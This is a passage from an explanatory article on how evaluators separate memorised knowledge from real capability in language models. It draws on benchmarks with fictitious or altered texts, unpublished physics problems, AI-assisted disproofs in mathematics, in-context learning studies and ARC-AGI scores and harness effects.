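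All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 95.7% on the real texts and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the details, the models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. They also lost between 1.9 and 9.3 points on questions whose answers the text stated outright, although three of those nine drops were not statistically significant. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding or keeping track of unfamiliar details, before any reasoning starts. People may have the same difficulty, but the main results include no human scores.

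Tighidet and colleagues also checked how often models ignored the fictitious text and gave the real-world answer. Such answers made up only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions, so they conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of failure. That seems right for the fictitious texts, because once the Apollo programme has a new name, new dates and new astronauts, little in the text would lead a model to recall the real answer. Recall may still have helped with the real texts.

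When the researchers replaced only some of the details, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered. A half-fictitious text contradicts what the model knows about the remaining real names, much as dictionary words clashed with the rules of the games. Unfamiliarity can't explain the recovery, because a fully fictitious text is the least familiar. Tests that mix real and invented details therefore measure both how well a model handles contradictions and how much it relies on memory.

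### Matched problems from two sciences

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, didn't disguise the knowledge that a problem requires but swapped it for knowledge from another science. Their benchmark has 144 pairs of problems with the same sequence of steps. In one pair, the physics problem asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 K in 49.2 litres, and the chemistry problem asks for the pH of a weak acid with concentration C = 0.10 and dissociation constant Kₐ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵:

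P = nRT/V = (2.0 × 0.0821 × 300)/49.2 ≈ 1.0 atmosphere

pH = −log √(KₐC) = −log √(1.8 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2.87

Both problems in a pair require the solver to recall a formula, substitute the values and compute the result. Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to find out why reasoning models sometimes do better than standard ones. They argue that if reasoning improves how a model carries out the steps, it should help with both problems in a pair, but if it only helps the model recall a formula, it may help with just one. They made five comparisons, each between a reasoning model and a standard one or between the same model with reasoning on and off. In 69 cases the reasoning version solved at least one problem that the standard version had missed, and in 63 of these it gained on only one problem in the pair. They conclude that about 91% of the gains depended on knowledge.

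The evidence for this is weak. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed without it, but missed 20 it had solved, as we would expect if the setting made no difference and the answers varied by chance. If 21 gains fell at random among the 288 problems, both problems would improve in only about 0.7 pairs, and the actual number was two. Gains on only one problem of a pair are therefore common even when they have nothing to do with knowledge.

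A pair also can't show a gain on both problems if the standard model had already solved one, and Abdaljalil and colleagues accept that their percentage is an upper bound. About 23% of all their requests to the models produced no valid answer. Problems with the same steps can also differ in difficulty, since the pH problem involves a square root and a logarithm while the gas problem needs only multiplication and division.

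### Chess positions far from known play

Chess lets evaluators estimate how familiar a question is without seeing the training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. Another third came from playing ten random moves for each side, and the rest from placing pieces at random. The researchers kept positions from the last two groups only if they were absent from the database.

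The table shows how often OpenAI's models proposed illegal moves:

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

At the lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in known openings to 51.6% with scattered pieces, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. The 72.0% includes many answers that ran past the length limit, and without them the rate is 54.3%.

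The quality of the legal moves fell too. Pleiss and colleagues measured it with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, which values positions in pawns. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 0.09 pawns per legal move in known openings and 1.86 when the pieces were scattered. But good moves may be harder to find in a strange position, and the study included no human players for comparison. The researchers therefore put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. They argue that someone who knows the rules should slow down in a strange position but not break the rules more often.

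Yet the rules are not equally easy to apply everywhere. When a player's king is under attack, or "in check", the only legal moves are those that end the attack. The player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions but only 0.4% of the openings. With scattered pieces, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the positions with check and just 0.9% of those without. Most of its failures thus come from a feature that scattering the pieces made common, and may have little to do with memory. GPT-4o is different. Even without check, its rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with scattered pieces. (These figures use standard chess notation, which gives slightly different rates from the square-to-square notation in the table.)

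Pleiss and colleagues also argue that progress is slowing where models can't rely on familiar patterns. They measured the average loss per move, counting an illegal move as a loss of ten pawns. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, this loss fell by 70% in known openings but by only 6% with scattered pieces. But moving GPT-5 from minimal to moderate reasoning cut the loss with scattered pieces by another 65%. The apparent slowdown comes from comparing GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 that had most of its reasoning switched off.

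### Do the drops shrink in newer models?

The size of a drop depends on how we measure it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost fewer points than the best models on the linguistics puzzles, but its error rate grew by a larger factor:

| Test | Who answered | Original | Altered | Drop in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingOly-TOO | Best model scores | 59% | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| LingOly-TOO, six easy problems | Volunteers | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 | 1.1 |
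| MemoReason | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| MemoReason | Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

A smaller drop in points doesn't show that a model has memorised less. With m = 0.4, memory adds 20 points when g = 0.5 but only 4 when g = 0.9, because the more able model would have solved most of those questions anyway.

Reasoning models often lose less accuracy than other models on altered questions. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) rewrote problems in logically equivalent but less familiar forms, and accuracy fell by roughly 20–30% for reasoning models and 45–50% for general-purpose ones. Two human evaluators got nearly everything right in both forms, scoring up to 99%, so the rewritten problems were probably not much harder. They could still have been somewhat harder without lowering such high scores by much.

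But more reasoning doesn't always help. In *MemoReason*, GPT-OSS-20B's gap between real and fictitious texts was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points at high effort, a difference small enough to be chance. Newer models don't consistently do better either. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions phrased like riddles but with no trick, so the literal answer was correct. All nine did worse on these than on real riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest. On average, the models looked for a trick in about half of these questions. Extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop, since removing the trick should make a question easier.

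In tests that use altered computer code, however, some of what looks like reliance on memory may be ordinary difficulty. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small language models on deliberately obscured programs. The reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as the people, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. Models without reasoning training showed almost no such correlation.

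An evaluator comparing two models can avoid much of this problem by comparing their scores on the same altered questions instead of their drops in score. Any extra difficulty then affects both models, though not necessarily equally. On the respelled linguistics puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30% with its reasoning mode off and 44% with it on. The model had the same stored knowledge in both runs, and the respelling left little of it usable, so most of the 14-point difference is probably a capability gain. For models released after the altered questions, the evaluator also has to check that the questions haven't leaked. *SynthWorlds* and *MemoReason* can both generate new names for each test.

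## Questions whose answers were never published

An altered question still resembles the original, so a model may benefit from having trained on the original. Evaluators can avoid this by asking questions with no published answer. They can use questions written after the developer collected the training data, since a model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist. They can also write questions and keep them private, which works as long as nobody leaks them. Or they can use problems that nobody has solved, which also stops a model from looking up the answer during the test.

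### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

OpenAI published GSM8K, the test with the egg question, in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new questions in the same style, without help from any language model. They called the test GSM1k and kept it private.

To check that the two tests were alike and equally hard, the researchers showed people four GSM8K questions and one GSM1k question and asked them to find the odd one out. People found it 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k questions and 4.1 GSM8K questions. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both tests.

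Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models scored lower, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores dropped had real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new questions.

The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been able to solve the questions without memorising the answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company probably didn't clean the data for that model alone. Memorised answers also add little to the score of a model that could solve most of the questions without them. The absence of a drop therefore shows that a model's score was a fair measure of its ability on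 this kind of question, though the model may still be contaminated.

A drop doesn't always come from memorised answers, either. One model with a large drop assigned a fairly low probability to GSM8K's text, which suggests that it was not trained on the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar material, or saved several versions of a model and released the one with the best GSM8K score. Part of that version's score may be luck, which won't carry over to a new test.

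Testing commercial models also meant sending the private questions to the companies' servers. The researchers thought the companies were unlikely to train on them, but held back a few extra questions in case they did.

### Tests divided by date and tests that grow

Evaluators can also sort existing questions by date. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about Java projects from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and used language models to mark the answers out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 on questions from before its training cut-off and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. The researchers attribute much of the models' success on the older questions to memorisation, and found that several of the models' answers closely matched the accepted ones on the site.

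But later questions may be harder because people have already asked the easy ones. They may also concern software that came out after the cut-off, in which case the model lacks background facts as well as the answer. Letting Claude search the project's code raised its score on later questions only to 5.68, so missing facts about the code probably don't explain the whole gap. Giving the same questions to a model with a later cut-off would be a better check. If memorisation causes the drop, the newer model's scores should start to fall at a later date.

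The questions in a fixed set do not stay new, so some developers keep adding to their tests. *PHYRD* (2026), a theoretical physics benchmark from October, has 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that change the conditions of one. Its developers plan to release dated additions based on new research. Models still fail some problems because of missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as algebra errors.

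Other difficult tests have little room left to measure progress. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), for which experts re-marked answers, found that leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated and that some of the marking was faulty.

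### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research problems with unpublished answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Most contributors adapted a problem from one of their recent papers, changing it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

For example, one problem is to calculate the Page time, a turning point in how a black hole releases information, in a four-dimensional model universe. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to find or remember that paper, rework its equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

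Five AI agents attempted all 50 problems twice, once with web search and once without. They could write and run programs both times.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.33 per problem and failed only one. That problem gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it, and no other agent solved it either.

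At first, Chandra and colleagues marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's. This is good evidence that Astra hadn't memorised the answers, because a model trained on the answer key would probably have repeated the key's mistakes. The evidence is especially useful because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the researchers couldn't rule out a leak.

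A model can recall published methods even when a problem's answer was never published. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, yet most agents did almost as well without web search. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Astra solved three fewer problems without web search, but each agent ran only once in each condition. If web access made no difference, three changed results would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

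But knowing the right formulas isn't enough to solve these problems. Gemini and GLM, with web access, applied the five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional Page time problem without adapting them. Astra's score therefore reflects both extensive knowledge of physics and the ability to apply it to new cases. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" because they extend known techniques and don't require great originality. They add that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

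### Erdős problems that were already solved

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a harder test of originality, but evaluators first need to know that the problems are unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". An earlier post by the mathematician Mark Sellke had said only that the problems were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

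Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*. On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom personally didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers rather than solving the problems itself. Bloom still thought its ability to search the literature was useful and impressive. Weil's post was later deleted.

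### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with a spacing of 1 has 180 such pairs. Reducing the spacing to 1/5 raises the number to 268, because points that were 5 apart are now 1 apart. These include points 5 steps apart in a straight line and points separated by 3 steps one way and 4 the other.

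Erdős used larger grids of this kind and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points that exceed this limit for some fixed ε. In a simplified version of the proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture.

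Nine mathematicians checked the model's proof and traced its ingredients in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. The mathematicians found that Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build such sequences, that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had proved a stronger result than the model needed, and that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose. Others had applied related sequences to codes and sphere packing. The mathematicians identified the use of such a sequence in this construction as a new ingredient.

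A computer-checked version lists more exactly what the proof depends on. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one with 14,831 lines that assumes only two earlier results without proving them. Such a list shows which theorems the argument needs, but not where the model got its ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, pointed out that OpenAI's paper didn't properly cite some closely related work. If a human author had left that work out, we would assume they didn't know about it, but a model may have trained on it.

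How much of the achievement was knowledge? W. T. Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might include looking for a counterexample, generalising Erdős's grid, and using a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature.

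But even a short list of hints can be hard to find. If each hint is a choice between two options, 10 hints allow 1,024 combinations and 40 allow about a trillion. Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from number systems and had thought of making them increasingly complicated, but found that approach too daunting. So for at least one expert, knowing the ingredients was not enough. The proof recombines known techniques, but finding a combination that solves a new problem is still a capability.

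### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map is locally reversible if inputs close to each other always give different outputs. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map is locally reversible everywhere, no two inputs can give the same output, however far apart they are.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, crediting Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to it. The counterexample is a map that is locally reversible everywhere but sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Anyone can check the example with a short calculation,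 so other mathematicians would probably have noticed if someone had published it before. They could much more easily miss a paper that solves an obscure Erdős problem.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao concluded that a brute-force computer search was highly unlikely to find the map. The map has degree seven, so the expression that tests for local reversibility could have degree 18, and about 1,300 of its coefficients must be zero for the test to succeed. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the three polynomials in the map have only 360 in total.

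However, a search guided by algebra would have had far fewer candidates to try. Tao's post explains the map as multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic polynomial with three different roots usually factors into such a pair in three ways, which is why three inputs give the same output. Tao's count is therefore evidence against a blind search, but it doesn't show how much the model relied on known algebra.

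According to Chandra and colleagues, by October 2026 AI agents had also solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture".

We can't tell from these successes how often the models fail. Daniel Litt, one of the nine who reviewed the unit distance proof, writes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood likewise notes that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Suppose one model solves 5 problems out of 1,000 and another solves 5 out of 10. If only the solved problems were published, the two models could look equally good, though the second is far more reliable. *TheoPhysEval* avoids this difficulty by counting the result on every problem.

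### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of discovery in which the evaluators already know the answer. They would train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They could repeat the test with other discoveries and count the failures too. Success would still involve some recombination of published ideas, because special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces had both been published by 1911.

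*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computation. The two were similar at basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, which suggests that missing knowledge caused much of talkie's disadvantage. The researchers suspect that badly scanned text and differences in subject matter account for some of the rest.

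They also tested whether such models could learn to write Python, which was created decades after their training text was written, from a few examples in the prompt. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern twins, although they improved slowly with scale. Their correct programs were all either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because a model that copies an example with small variations could find the right change by luck in 100 attempts.

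Other models trained on old text are also weak. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*, scored 27.9% on difficult school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. A smaller modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 51.6%. If TypewriterLM failed to derive general relativity, we would learn little about what a stronger model could do. More old text may help. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists other models trained on up to 80 billion tokens of old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion.

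Keeping later knowledge out is also hard. An early version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the larger version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can enter the training data when a document is misdated or when an old book includes a later introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from their collection, but couldn't guarantee that nothing modern remained. In Hassabis's test, a single misdated physics textbook could give the model the answer.

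## Learning from material in the prompt

A model can also pick up information during the test itself, from text that the evaluator places before the question. In-context learning means using examples or instructions in the prompt to do a task, with no change to the model's weights. Suppose a prompt contains three examples and a question:

- 2 dax 3 = 8
- 5 dax 4 = 22
- 3 dax 6 = 20
- 7 dax 2 = ?

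"Dax" is an invented word, so the model has to infer a rule from the examples. "Multiply the numbers and add 2" fits all three and gives 16. Now suppose the prompt is "cat → chat, dog → chien, bread → ?". The examples show that the task is to translate into French, but not that the French word for "bread" is *pain*, so a model that answers correctly must already have known the word.

Most prompts fall between these two. Even the dax question resembles the many "guess the rule" puzzles on the web. Examples that raise a model's score may have taught it a new task or only shown it which familiar task to do.

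### Recognising a task or learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate these effects by changing the labels on the examples. They used 16 datasets in which the model has to sort texts into categories. For film reviews, the three versions would look like this:

| Labels | "A delight from start to finish" | "Two hours I'll never get back" |
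|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative |
| Random | negative | negative |
| Arbitrary symbols | 7 | 3 |

With random labels, the model can still tell that the task is to judge reviews as positive or negative, but it can't learn anything from how reviews and labels are paired. Success therefore depends on task recognition, which means the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it learned in pretraining. When the labels are arbitrary symbols, they no longer indicate the task, so the model has to learn from the pairs which symbol goes with which kind of review. Pan and colleagues call this task learning. They reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt because models tended to associate "0" with negative reviews.

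With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing after eight examples. Larger models and more examples raised the score only slightly. With symbols in place of the labels, scores rose with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the correct labels.

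But the examples don't have to teach much. Two symbols can stand for two categories in only two ways, so the model just has to find out which symbol means "positive". It had already learned in pretraining to tell a good review from a bad one. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scores with symbols rose more slowly. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the prompt to a concept it already has.

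Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with more of this competition tend to be worse at in-context learning. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that whether a model recognises a task depends on the task itself, and not on whether the prompt contains examples similar to the question. An evaluator therefore can't rule out recognition just by choosing examples unlike the question. A stricter test needs a task that the model can't do at all without the prompt.

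### Translating a language from one book

Kalamang is a recently documented language that was practically absent from models' training data. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues introduced *Machine Translation from One Book*, which tests whether a model can translate between Kalamang and English after reading a grammar book in its prompt. They suggested that models could use the book's linguistic knowledge to translate.

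The book has about 500 pages and was written for linguists. It contains grammatical explanations and more than 1,000 Kalamang sentences with English translations. In one of these sentences, *sor=at* means "fish", and the ending *-at* marks it as the object of the verb. A model could learn the ending's function from the explanation or copy "fish" from the translation.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, split the book to find out which part helped. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of it and had the model translate 100 test sentences. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, measure how closely the letters and words of a translation match a reference version:

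| Text in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Translation into English was as good with only the book's translated sentences and words as with the whole book. Translation into Kalamang was 3.6 points better with the whole book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers presented the sentences more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each. A plain word list led to better translations than the book's explanations in both directions, though it was only a ninth as long.

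Across the prompts, scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the text. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra words they contained. Most of the improvement therefore looks like a knowledge gain, since the prompt supplied words that the model didn't have in its weights. However, the scoring method may exaggerate this, because a translation with the right words and the wrong endings still shares most of its letters with the reference, so learning the grammar could raise the score by only a few points.

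For that reason, two further tests are useful. In one, Gemini had to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words rearranged. In the other, it had to label the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word. The translated sentences again helped much more than the explanations. Adding a list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order, to the sentences improved the results by up to 3 points on the rearranged sentences and 0.7 points on the labelling. So the model could make some use of grammar, but apparently not when a linguist explained it in prose.

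Adding a book to the prompt can even lower a model's score. Gemini already had some ability in Guarani, and its score for translating into the language fell from 26.6 to 22.2 when the prompt included a whole Guarani grammar.

These results come from a 2024 model, and newer ones may benefit more from the explanations. Anyone repeating the experiment should first test the model with no Kalamang material in the prompt, as Aycock and colleagues did, because the Kalamang book is public and a model trained on it could translate without being given it.

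### When the missing fact is already in the weights

The Kalamang experiments supplied facts that the model lacked. A similar method can show how much missing facts matter on an ordinary science test. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called KRUX. A strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, works through a question. A model then extracts general facts from that working, leaving out the answer and anything specific to the question. A weaker model then attempts the same question with those facts in its prompt.

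The weaker models were a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of each on about 462,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, which taught it to reason at length without teaching it any more science. For comparison, each model attempted the questions with facts extracted from its own reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

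| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen, maths-trained | 39.5% | 53.5% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% | 47.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama, maths-trained | 36.2% | 53.8% | 59.7% | 69.0% |

Facts from R1 raised Qwen's GPQA score by 13 points, more than twice the gain from maths training. The maths-trained models also improved when given the facts, so better reasoning hadn't made up for whatever they were missing.

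The models may have lacked knowledge of which facts mattered rather than the facts themselves, and a list drawn up by a strong solver supplies both. Giving someone PV = nRT with a question about gas pressure also tells them to use that formula rather than one of the dozens of others they learned at school. Li and colleagues recognise that their models may have known many of the facts and failed to recall them. Mixing R1's facts with other true statements from the same field would help separate the two explanations, because the model would then have to choose which ones to use.

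They tested recall directly by writing questions about the facts that the maths-trained models had used on GPQA and asking both versions of each model. The original Qwen got 72.3% right and the maths-trained one 73.0%. For Llama, the figures were 70.9% and 68.9%. The training had evidently not added much scientific knowledge.

Yet the facts that the maths-trained models recalled while working were more useful. When the original models received these facts in place of their own, Qwen's MMLU-Pro score rose from 59.0% to 63.7% and Llama's from 47.7% to 53.9%. This closed more than half of the gap between each original model and its maths-trained copy. The original models could state these facts when asked, but didn't recall them when a question required them.

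This improvement is hard to classify as either a knowledge gain or a capability gain. The model stored no new facts, but judging by its answers, it would seem to know more science. It became better at searching its own memory, an ability that carries over to new questions. A higher score on a closed-book test of facts therefore doesn't prove that the newer model has stored more facts. The formula S = m + (1 − m)g also treats m as a fixed stock of answers, but how much of that stock a model can use depends partly on how well it searches.

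### ARC-AGI

Science questions always draw on stored facts. Chollet designed ARC-AGI, the puzzles with which he hoped to measure how efficiently a system learns, to need almost none. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three, and then an input grid for which the solver must produce the output. The grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten values, normally displayed as colours. Here is a very small invented example, with slashes between the rows:

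| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 000 / 030 / 000 | 030 / 333 / 030 |
| Second pair | 500 / 000 / 000 | 555 / 500 / 500 |
| Test | 000 / 002 / 000 | ? |

The first pair alone could fit a rule of colouring the cells next to the marked one. The second pair rules this out, because the colour reaches the far corners. The rule is to colour the marked cell's whole row and column, so the answer is 002 / 222 / 002. Every real puzzle has a different rule, and the solver gets two attempts.

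People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has more complex rules, but at least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles without training.

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

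ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports. ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize lists these scores for later models:

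| Model | Date listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions to fit in the prompt. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for such a change.

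ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at its highest effort setting, and 17.5% and 98.0% at low effort. The model's weights were the same, so the difference came from how much of its earlier work remained available to it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives Standard scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest so far. The table shows both models' higher scores with the adapter.

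This makes some comparisons in the table unreliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score about the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. That gap may reflect a large difference in ability that didn't show up in the puzzle scores, but Astra's results at low effort show that the harness alone can produce a gap of that size.

### What practice on similar puzzles proves

Developers have raised their ARC-AGI scores partly by training on similar puzzles. OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training set. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest for programs that run on limited computing power. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles after training on many artificial ones. It also used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each new puzzle before the model answers. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, but both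 methods use information from the puzzle. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

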